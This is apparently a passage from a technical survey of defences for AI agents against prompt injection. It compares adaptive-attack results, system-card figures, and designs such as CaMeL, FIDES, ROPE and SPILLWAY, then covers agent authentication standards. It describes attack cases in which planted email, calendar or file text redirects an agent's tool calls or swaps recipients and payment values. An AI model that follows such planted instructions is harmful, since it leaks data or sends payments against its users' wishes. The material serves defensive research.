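The four defences perform similarly against fixed attacks but very differently against adaptive ones. The largest change was for MELON, an earlier detector that also runs the agent a second time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of attacks against it rose from zero to 82%. Good results against fixed attacks are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

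AttriGuard resisted attacks best, with attackers succeeding in 6 of 61 cases on Llama and 4 of 61 on Gemini. The Gemini figure was the same after 500 attempts, so more persistence didn't help the attacker. The successful attacks all aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which can look like a reasonable step when the user has asked for information. AttriGuard has trouble with such attacks because the user's request partly supports the action.

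However, He and colleagues used a stronger setting for the adaptive test than for the tests of usefulness and time. On another model, GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger setting reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71% to 68%. The table therefore slightly understates the loss of usefulness at the setting that produced AttriGuard's adaptive result. The sample of 61 is also small, so the true rates could easily be several points higher or lower.

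He et al. point out that a company could run AttriGuard on a model with SecAlign-style training, so an attacker would have to get past both defences.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document reporting the model's test results, separates injection results by type of task, number of attempts, and whether Anthropic's additional safeguards are on. As VentureBeat reported, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

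The same model could therefore look perfectly safe or badly exposed depending on the task it was given. The results also show, again, that some attacks were harder than others. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would mean that 86% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts, yet about a fifth had still not succeeded after 200.

Two months later, Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that card, compares Mythos Preview with two earlier models.

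| Model | Graphical interface, one attempt | Browser, safeguards off | Browser, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

In the browser test's 148 scenarios, attacks broke Opus 4.6 in 119 without safeguards and 11 with them, so most of its protection came from the safeguards. Attacks broke Mythos Preview in one scenario without safeguards and none with them, so the model resisted almost everything by itself. This is a much larger improvement than any academic defence achieved against adaptive attacks, and it didn't require the agent to run each step several times.

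Later models have largely kept that level of resistance. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, reports the best result until then on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding test from the same card that allowed 200 adaptive attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attack success rate in coding had been 0% for the older Opus 4.6, so either Anthropic made the test harder or Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable within one card than across cards.

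Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the true success rate in browsers were 2%, a set of 129 scenarios would show no successes about 7% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that the problem is solved. Some attacks also still succeeded on the general test, so a company whose assistant mostly reads mail can't assume that the browser result applies.

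Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. The card also shows that resisting injection is separate from refusing harmful requests. When Anthropic compared models as agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 was the least likely to refuse a malicious request from its user.

Cheaper models are also getting better at resisting injection. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Companies are likely to use such a model to sort large volumes of mail or support tickets, where it will read a lot of text from strangers.

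Anthropic chooses most of these tests and has an interest in good results. Gray Swan's benchmark also shows improvement, which gives some outside support. On that benchmark, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts, while The Decoder reported rates of up to 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. All three models are now old, so those figures are weak evidence of which developer is ahead today.

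### What a lower rate is worth

No defence has been shown to stop every attack, but lowering the success rate can still help, even if it only delays a successful attack, because the attacker needs more attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six on average at a success rate of 17.8%, and about 230 at 0.43%. Sending 230 strange emails to one employee gives the company many chances to notice and block the sender.

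This reply is strongest when attackers have to test their attacks on the target itself. An attacker who can buy the same assistant can test attacks on their own copy, where the victim can't see them, and send only the version that works. The copy won't have the victim's files, and the attacker won't know what the employee will ask that day, so an attack that worked in testing may still fail on the victim. But testing on a copy still makes attempts much easier than the simple calculation suggests.

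An attacker who doesn't care which company is the victim can also send one email to each of 10,000 assistants. About 1,780 of these attacks would succeed at a rate of 17.8%, and about 43 at 0.43%. The lower rate would spare more than 1,700 companies. What the other 43 lose depends on what their assistants can reach, so a company that connects its assistant to more platforms because the model is safer could cancel out much of the gain.

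## Limiting what untrusted text can cause an agent to do

Some defences are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and use ordinary software to block the harmful tool call. The hard part is writing rules that still allow legitimate requests.

### Patterns that restrict the agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

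| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content those calls carry |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
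| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, if it is in the retrieved data |

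In the plan-then-execute pattern, an agent chooses its tool calls before it reads untrusted text. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the model commits to two tool calls, one to read today's entries and one to email John. A malicious calendar entry therefore can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

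Fixing the plan stops a good share of attacks without further checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 pairings of task and attack in the banking part of AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan written from the user's request. For example, if the user wants a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. In the other 47, the plan already includes the tool the attacker wants, so the system must also check the values passed to that tool.

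These restrictions make an agent less flexible. If an employee mentions one late order and the assistant finds two, it can't change its plan to ask about the second. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this and choose a pattern to suit each application. A fixed menu of actions is enough for a customer service chatbot but not for a mail and calendar assistant, for which they suggest a fixed plan, a pair of models or a program.

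### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines a program with the pair of models that Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass along without seeing their contents.

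Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this. If the quarantined model has to find Bob's email address in some meeting notes, an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the software will send Bob's document there. CaMeL closes the gap by keeping track of where each value came from. The process, as Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes it, runs like this:

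1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
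4. The interpreter tags every value, and a value derived from another inherits its tags. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, lists two kinds of tag: the sources a value came from and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a small piece of code that looks at the tags. The call then goes ahead, or the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

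Willison points out that separating the two models can also help privacy. The privileged model has to be capable, so it will probably run on a vendor's servers, but it receives only the user's request. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it, and the vendor would then never receive the mail or the files.

### One request on the office assistant

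Suppose the employee types "send the contract to the address in Anna's message". The privileged model might write something like this:

```
message  = find_email(sender="Anna")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", message)
contract = find_file("contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The interpreter would then hold these values, assuming the company trusts its own file store and distrusts incoming mail.

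| Value | Source | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | The employee's request | The employee | Yes |
| `message` | Incoming mail | The employee and Anna | No |
| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `message` | The employee and Anna | No |
| `contract` | The file store | Company staff | Yes |

The policies let the assistant search mail and files freely, but a sensible policy for sending mail would require a trusted recipient who also has permission to read the attachment. The value `address` is tainted, meaning it comes from an untrusted source, so it fails this check unless it matches an address the company already knows and has cleared to see the contract. If it fails, the interpreter stops before the last line and asks the employee.

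Suppose Anna's message also contains a planted instruction to email the customer list to an outsider, perhaps because somebody has broken into her account. Only the quarantined model reads the message, and although it may well follow the instruction, it can return only one email address. No line of the program opens the customer database, so the list is not sent.

An attacker can still tamper with the address. The employee asked for whatever address is in the message, so an attacker's address placed there fits the request. The interpreter tracks where the address came from but can't tell whether it belongs to Anna's lawyer or a thief. The first line of the program is also vulnerable, because if the mail search matches senders by display name, a stranger who signs up as "Anna" can supply the address. In both cases CaMeL shows the employee a question on screen instead of letting the theft happen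 silently, but the contract is safe only if the employee notices that something is wrong.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks. Turning the checks off roughly doubled that rate but let a few attacks through. On one model, three attacks succeeded in 141 runs where the plan already contained the tool the attacker needed.

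Two more attacks succeeded in a way that the fixed plan should have prevented. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model, which couldn't see the file, wrote a program with a branch for each tool so that it could carry out any instruction in the file. This was a clever way to do what the user asked, but it gave control to whoever had written the file.

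Other tests show the same trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that attacks in a set of newly written cases succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, the model that deletes planted instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. Many companies would choose PromptArmor on those figures, but He and colleagues found that attackers who adapt can often beat it. CaMeL checks where data such as an address came from, which an attacker can't change by rewording an email.

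CaMeL fails some tasks for reasons that have little to do with security. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs to know the exact format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave the format out, because an ordinary agent can look at the result. A developer can add the formats once with modest effort. CaMeL has a deeper problem with tasks in which the plan has to change partway through. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents have to revise their plans as they go.

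*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists three gaps in the protection: CaMeL trusts the user's first request completely, it doesn't prevent manipulated output, and it can leak information through side channels such as how long a program takes to run. Because the first request is trusted, a user who pastes text from a website into it could paste in an attack. Garby and colleagues add that the tags can miss information revealed by which steps a program skips or by the interpreter blocking a run. Each blocked run reveals very little, but a program that keeps retrying can reveal a great deal.

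To address this, they built an agent and proved its tracking correct, checking the proof with the proof checker Lean. On the banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, and the agent completed about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. Much of that gain depends on a command called "endorse", which lets the program treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. The planning model has to decide whether to endorse a value before reading it.

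Both successful attacks relied on that command. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The proof was still correct, because it covers only values the program has not endorsed. Without the command, the agent would have refused the attacker's payment, but also every honest payment of the same kind. Garby and colleagues note that independent teams keep encountering this case, and they interpret it as a limit of the whole approach.

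### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label, and whatever a program computes from that data inherits the label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a version that Microsoft researchers built for agents.

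FIDES gives data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and data combined from several sources is untrusted if any of them is. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Two rules then decide whether a tool call can run. Let $\ell_0$ be the integrity label of the model's decision to make the call, and let $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ be the labels of the values it passes to the tool. With $\sqcup$ standing for the mixing just described, the first rule is

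$$\ell_0 \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n = T$$

The left side equals $T$ only if every part of the call is trusted. In words, low-integrity data may not determine a sensitive action. The second rule concerns where data goes. If $S$ is the set of people who may read the data and $R$ is the set who would receive it, the call needs

$$R \subseteq S$$

so that nobody receives something they had no right to see. The second rule doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits the damage, since a misdirected agent can still send a file only to people who were entitled to it.

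Under the first rule, an ordinary agent that reads one stranger's email can't do anything of consequence afterward, because its whole context becomes untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values in variables, as CaMeL does, so the planning model's context stays trusted. It can also apply the rule to only some values. For example, a message's recipient might have to be trusted while its body may contain text from the web, so that the assistant can email someone a summary of a web page.

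The planning model sometimes needs information from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES has a quarantined model return that information in a restricted form, in this case yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. The same method would help with Anna's message if the address were already among the employee's contacts. The quarantined model would pick one contact from the list, and an attacker could at most make it pick the wrong one. The method wouldn't help with a new address, and the employee probably pointed to the message because the address was new.

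The table gives Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed in each setting.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
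| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The checks stop the attacks, whichever agent they are applied to. Hiding values in variables mainly restores some of the usefulness lost to the checks, but far from all of it. A stronger model reduces the loss, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The zeros depend partly on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded 20 successes against the ordinary agent with checks and three against FIDES. Costa and colleagues excluded all of them. In some cases, AgentDojo had counted a call that the checks had blocked. In others, the policy allowed what the attacker wanted, such as a Slack message without a link. Costa and colleagues also labelled as untrusted exactly those fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use and will have to guess which ones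 strangers can write to.

FIDES does not prevent indirect leaks. Someone who can see which tools an agent called may infer something about the private data that led to those calls. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every visible action once the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

### The right action with the wrong value

When an attacker swaps the address in Anna's message, the agent still takes the action its user wanted, but with a recipient the attacker chose. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this parameter poisoning, and the attacker can also use it to change an amount or a place. The researchers built 144 test cases on AgentDojo, each with and without an attack. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 93% of the time with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 58% of the time with GPT-4o.

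Defences that look for unwanted actions have little to detect in these attacks. AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in its developers' own tests, but let through 74% of these attacks on the Qwen model. CaMeL with its policies let through one attack in 144, by far the best result, but it completed 44% of ordinary tasks, compared with 90% for the undefended agent.

Wang and colleagues' own defence, AuthorityFlow, aims to let the agent complete more of its tasks. It uses the user's request to determine which sources may settle which facts, and fixes these rules before checking any value. For example, the agent may use a hotel review to choose a hotel, but not to get the account number for paying it. When the agent proposes a tool call, a language model traces each value to its supporting text. The call runs only if that text does support the value and comes from a permitted source.

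This defense cut successful attacks on the Qwen model from 93% to 9% and kept 83% of ordinary tasks. But in most attacked runs, the agent still didn't finish the user's task after the bad value was blocked. Wang and colleagues then added a step that looks for a legitimate replacement value, which raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 27% to 58%.

AuthorityFlow offers no guarantee, because a language model does the tracing and judging, and the results depend heavily on which model is used. With Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 24% of the time. Wang and colleagues list the checking model's robustness against clever deception as future work. They also assume that the attacker can't alter the user's request, the tools or the company's protected records.

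### Trusting a value because of who supplied it

ROPE, the defence that Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, makes its final check without the language model, using evidence that platforms already hold, such as the verified sender of an email or the account behind a transaction. If an attacker plants a sentence saying that an email is from Anna, the sentence doesn't change the sender that the mail platform recorded.

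First, the developers list every tool that changes something or sends something out, mark its sensitive values, such as a payee, and set a default rule for where each value may come from. They do this once for each set of tools. Then, for each request, a model called the router reads only the request and some trusted account facts, identifies the sources the user pointed to, and adjusts the rules to match. The agent can change its plan freely as it works. Meanwhile, ordinary software records the origin of everything the agent reads and, before a sensitive call, checks that each marked value appears whole in a text from a permitted source.

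For the contract, the router would list Anna as a source. An address in mail from Anna's verified account would pass without the employee having to approve it, while an address in a stranger's message signed "Anna" would fail. This is clearly better than blocking both addresses or asking the employee about both. But ROPE treats a verified email as a single unit, so an attacker's address could presumably still pass if Anna forwarded a thread containing it.

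An undefended agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, the same agent completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With the best earlier defence that had strong security, it completed 18.3% of tasks. Attacks that an automated attacker tuned against ROPE did hardly any better, which fits the design because rewording a message doesn't change who sent it.

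Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written never reaches a guarded part of a tool call. The proof assumes accurate records of origin, protected records that strangers can't write to, a complete list of sensitive values, and trustworthy tools with accurate descriptions. It would not cover the attack on WhatsApp users, which used a malicious tool description.

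Across both benchmarks and all the models they tested, 51 fixed attacks still worked, and Ma and colleagues sorted every one:

- In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to its user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and no tool call was involved.
- In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named.
- In seven, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely to text that an attacker could write.

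ROPE also blocks legitimate tasks that depend on information found only in untrusted text. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill according to the instructions on the bill. The payee's account number appeared nowhere else, so ROPE refused the payment. Of the 96 ordinary runs that failed after ROPE had refused a call, 83 involved this kind of task.

The router can make mistakes, and cheaper models make more of them. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 5.8% of the time because the router relaxed too many rules. A company can set the software to ignore every relaxation. This reduced successful attacks to zero with all four routers, but with the cheaper ones the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

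### Checking destinations by the field they came from

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) don't use the router in *SPILLWAY*. They observe that tools usually return identities in separate fields, such as an email's sender or a channel's members, while injected instructions arrive in free text, such as the body of a message. Their software allows a destination if the user named it. It also allows one that a read-only tool returned in an identity field, provided the destination doesn't also appear in free text. A filter removes passages that look like instructions before the agent reads them. A small local model can reverse a refusal, unless the destination was in a removed passage.

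This check would reject the address in the body of Anna's message. A fixed rule for sources the user pointed to might then allow it, or the local model might, so some of the protection for this request again depends on a model's judgement.

Lim and colleagues ran 2,847 attacked pairings on AgentDojo with three models, using the benchmark's standard attack, and nothing reached an attacker's destination in any of them. Under attack, the defended agents completed 47% of their tasks, compared with 42% for undefended agents, because the filter removed text that would have distracted them. Without attacks, they completed 52%, compared with 54% for undefended agents. The defence added less than half a second per task in the settings they timed.

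On the one model where Lim and colleagues tested the destination check without the filter, there were still zero successful attacks. This matters because one of the filter's rules matches the standard attack's own formatting, so the zero would be weak evidence for the defence if it depended on the filter. A larger doubt is whether SPILLWAY would stop attackers who study it. The tuned attacks in the tests were reused from other researchers, who had optimised them against other targets. Even so, a few worked, including about two of 144 in one banking set.

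The guarantee covers attackers who can write only free text. Anyone who emails an office assistant also fills in an identity field, the sender, so a stranger's address would enter the list of identities that tools have returned. Lim and colleagues tested this in 126 cases, but only one of the attacks worked on the undefended agent. SPILLWAY blocked that attack, but this is little evidence of how it would fare against better ones. The guarantee also excludes harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient and false statements in the agent's answer, which together account for most of ROPE's failures.

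Lim and colleagues also reran ROPE with the router its developers used, and attacks succeeded in three of seven settings. Ma and colleagues had already recorded successful attacks in two of those settings. In the third, online shopping, Lim and colleagues measured a 4.4% attack success rate, where Ma and colleagues had recorded no successes.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a rule of thumb that a company can apply to an agent it already has, whereas all of these systems need a developer to build something. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the company should have some other reliable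 check.

The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers altered records and payments, because its third property includes changing things. The contract request has all three properties, since the assistant reads Anna's message, opens a private file and sends mail. Most of the jobs that make an office assistant useful also have all three, so in practice the rule means supervising them.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and posts from a company's public account could publish something abusive in the company's name without access to any private data. A defender of the rule could reasonably count the public account as a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. But almost any account worth connecting is sensitive in that sense, so applying the rule would then require supervision in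 nearly every case.

Counting by session has a weakness too. An agent that reads no untrusted text today may load a memory file that a stranger's email altered last week. The rule gives the right answer only if the company counts that file as untrusted input.

### Asking a person

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on human approval in hard cases. A person can have information that the software lacks, such as who Anna's lawyer is or whether anyone ordered the goods on an invoice. Approval works best against actions that look strange, such as a payment in the middle of a request for a summary, but fixed plans and origin checks already stop many of those. The person is left to judge the plausible cases, such as an unfamiliar address in a message from a familiar colleague, and someone who sees only the address has little more to go on than the interpreter did.

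The standard objection to asking people to confirm an agent's actions is fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions, and that constant confirmation defeats much of the purpose of automation. Costa and colleagues add that an attacker may manipulate the person as well as the model. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among the limitations of their system, CaMeL. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He notes that experts make mistakes too, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag.

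None of this measures how often people approve actions without reading them. Hunt's mistake is one anecdote about a different kind of decision, and Invariant Labs gave no figure when it wrote that many users choose "Always Allow". The worry is still reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee is asked to approve 50 actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. On average, the first malicious request comes after 200 working days. By then the employee has approved about 10,000 harmless requests, which can encourage them to click yes without reading.

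Asking people for approval less often should help, which is a good reason to accept the extra work of tracking labels. In Costa and colleagues' Slack tests, an ordinary agent with policy checks completed 20% of its tasks and FIDES completed 48%. If the software asked a person wherever it now refuses, FIDES would presumably ask about fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. ROPE would not need to ask about Anna's address when the message really came from Anna's account.

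More informative confirmation prompts should also help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracing where data came from could make human checks more efficient. If the prompt is only "Send email?", the employee has nothing to check. CaMeL's tags contain enough information to show that the address came from a message that arrived this morning and isn't in the employee's contacts, and that the attachment is a contract only staff may read. An employee who sees those details might phone Anna before approving the email.

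## Authentication and delegated permission for agents

A thief with a stolen token bypasses the agent's software, so the platform has to judge each request by the information sent with it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the sign-in standards body OpenID Foundation, describes this as judging whether this agent may perform this action for this person at this time.

The platform needs to establish who the agent is and whom it is acting for (authentication), then decide whether the action is allowed (authorization). Many agents give the platform much less information than this requires. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, points out that a static API key does not prove who is presenting it. Anyone who obtains the key can make the same calls.

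### Whose identity the agent uses

A company can let an agent use an employee's login, give the agent an identity of its own, or have it act on the employee's behalf under both identities.

| Arrangement | Who appears in the log | What the agent may do | Effect of cancelling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The employee | Anything the employee may do | Signs the employee out too |
| Own identity | The agent | Whatever the company gave the agent | Stops the agent for all its users |
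| On behalf of a user | Both | Only what both may do | Stops the agent for that employee |

NIST describes agents using an employee's login as a common pattern, and it is the quickest to set up. However, nobody can tell afterwards whether the employee or the agent took an action, which matters a good deal for payments and health records. Agents that operate a browser usually use borrowed logins, and South notes that these agents bypass the controls platforms build into their APIs.

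Giving an agent its own identity works well when it acts for no one in particular, such as when it checks stock levels overnight. It works less well for the office assistant, which would need access to everything that any of the 200 employees it serves may see. This recreates the confused deputy problem, because a junior employee could ask for the salary file and the file store would check only the assistant's permissions.

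A platform that knows both identities can limit each call to the overlap of three sets:

$$P = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap S$$

Here $P_{\text{user}}$ is what the employee may do, $P_{\text{agent}}$ is what the company lets the agent do for any user, and $S$ is the scope of the token. If the employee may read and edit all customer records, the company bars the agent from editing, and the token covers only orders, then the agent can only read orders. The standards described below transmit the information this rule needs, but each platform has to enforce it.

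The rule assumes one user. An agent in a group chat takes requests from people with different permissions and answers them all in the same chat, and South found no widely used protocol that supports this. Limiting the agent to the permissions that everyone in the chat shares would be safe, but a single guest with few permissions could make it nearly useless.

### One delegated call

Suppose that the employee asks the office assistant about the late order again, and that the company's own authorization server, which issues tokens, controls access to the customer database.

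The employee first connects the database through an OAuth consent screen. A temporary code then comes back through the browser, and an attacker who steals it could exchange it for a token. A technique called PKCE prevents this by requiring a secret to redeem the code. The assistant's software generates the secret at random before it opens the browser, and at first sends the server only a hash of it. The software sends the secret itself when it redeems the code, so an attacker who intercepts only the code can't use it. PKCE doesn't help if the attacker started the sign-in and tricked the employee into approving it, because the attacker then has the secret.

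The resulting token may cover far more than one order. Under the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, the assistant's software sends this token back to the authorization server with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token that covers only the present job. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, the new token can list the user and the agent in separate fields. Its contents might look like this:

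```
sub:    the employee
act:    the office assistant
aud:    the customer database
scope:  read orders
exp:    five minutes from now
```

Someone who steals this token can read orders for five minutes, whereas the original token might have let them edit every record for months. The original still exists, and the software has to keep it somewhere safer than the places the new token passes through. RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to have narrower permissions than the original, so the company's policy determines what it permits. The standard also allows a token without the `act` field, and leaving that field out would make the agent's actions appear to be the employee's.

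The `aud` (audience) field limits the token to one recipient. When the assistant's software requests the token, it names the customer database using a parameter that RFC 8707 defines, and every other platform should refuse that token. If criminals take over the code host and collect the tokens that agents send it, they can't use those tokens to open the customer database.

A thief could still copy the token from a log and present it directly to the database. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. DPoP (RFC 9449) instead ties the token to a key. The assistant's software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the software signs a short message containing the request's web address, its HTTP method, the time and a one-off identifier. The database checks the signature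 against the fingerprint, and a thief can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) gives similar protection through a certificate that the software presents when it opens the encrypted connection.

Key-bound tokens would have made the Salesloft Drift theft harder. A thief with the tokens could not have queried Salesforce without also copying Drift's private key. Hardware that never releases the private key prevents that copying. Malware on the same machine could still use the hardware to sign requests, but the thief would need to keep access to that machine.

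### When one agent calls another

The office assistant might pass part of a job to a billing agent, which might call a payment service. RFC 8693 can record this chain by nesting one `act` field inside another, but it requires the recipient to base its decision only on the user and the most recent agent. Earlier agents are listed only for information. The payment service would need its own rule to refuse any request that had passed through the office assistant.

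*AI Identity* reports that NIST's agent identity project and industry guidance both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a barrier to adoption by companies. South adds that there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step. An agent that delegates a subtask to another may pass on all of its own permissions.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests one token that describes the agent and another, signed by the user, that authorizes it and states when the authority ends. A service would check that the two match before granting access. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a draft specification for carrying the limits of a request along the whole chain. It also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which replace a broad scope such as "make payments" with a description of one payment. These requests seem especially useful for agents,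 because a token for a payment of $80 to a named supplier would be of little use to anyone who stole it.

### Identity without a stored key

Token exchange requires the assistant's software to prove its own identity. If it does this with a secret in a configuration file, a thief can steal that secret instead. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) identifies running programs without a stored secret. SPIRE software commonly implements it.

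1. An administrator registers what the assistant's program looks like when it runs, such as which packaged version it is and which system account starts it.
2. When the program starts, it asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. It presents no password or key.
3. The component gets facts about the program from the operating system, or from the system that launched it, and compares them with the registered description.
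4. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and SPIRE replaces each one before it expires.

A thief who reads the configuration file finds no key, and a certificate copied from memory soon expires. This would help with the keys that Trail of Bits found in local files, but only where the platform accepts this kind of identity. Many outside services accept only their own API keys, which the company still has to store.

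SPIFFE identifies the program making a request, but not the conversation or intention behind it. If planted text makes a coding agent run a command inside its own container, SPIRE may treat the command's certificate request as a routine one from the registered program. An assistant that handles a hundred employees' conversations in one process would have one SPIFFE identity for all of them, so the platform would need to get each employee's identity from another source.

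### The MCP rules

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) appeared on 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies the draft OAuth 2.1 standard to agents. The MCP server is the platform, and the MCP client is the software that holds a token. Authorization remains optional, but a client that uses it must state which server a token is for, even if the authorization server ignores the statement. The MCP server must reject any token issued for a different recipient.

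An MCP server that calls another service, such as a mail platform, must not forward the token it received from the assistant. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token from the mail platform's own authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can reach the others. It also warns that when a token is forwarded, the mail platform's logs may show a caller other than the server that sent the request, and the platform may wrongly treat the token as already checked by the server.

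The ban leaves open how the server should get the second token while preserving the identities of the employee and the agent. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from before the July version, says the specification leaves this to each developer and that companies are improvising. It cites an open request for MCP to explicitly support on-behalf-of token exchange. South identified the same gap in 2025.

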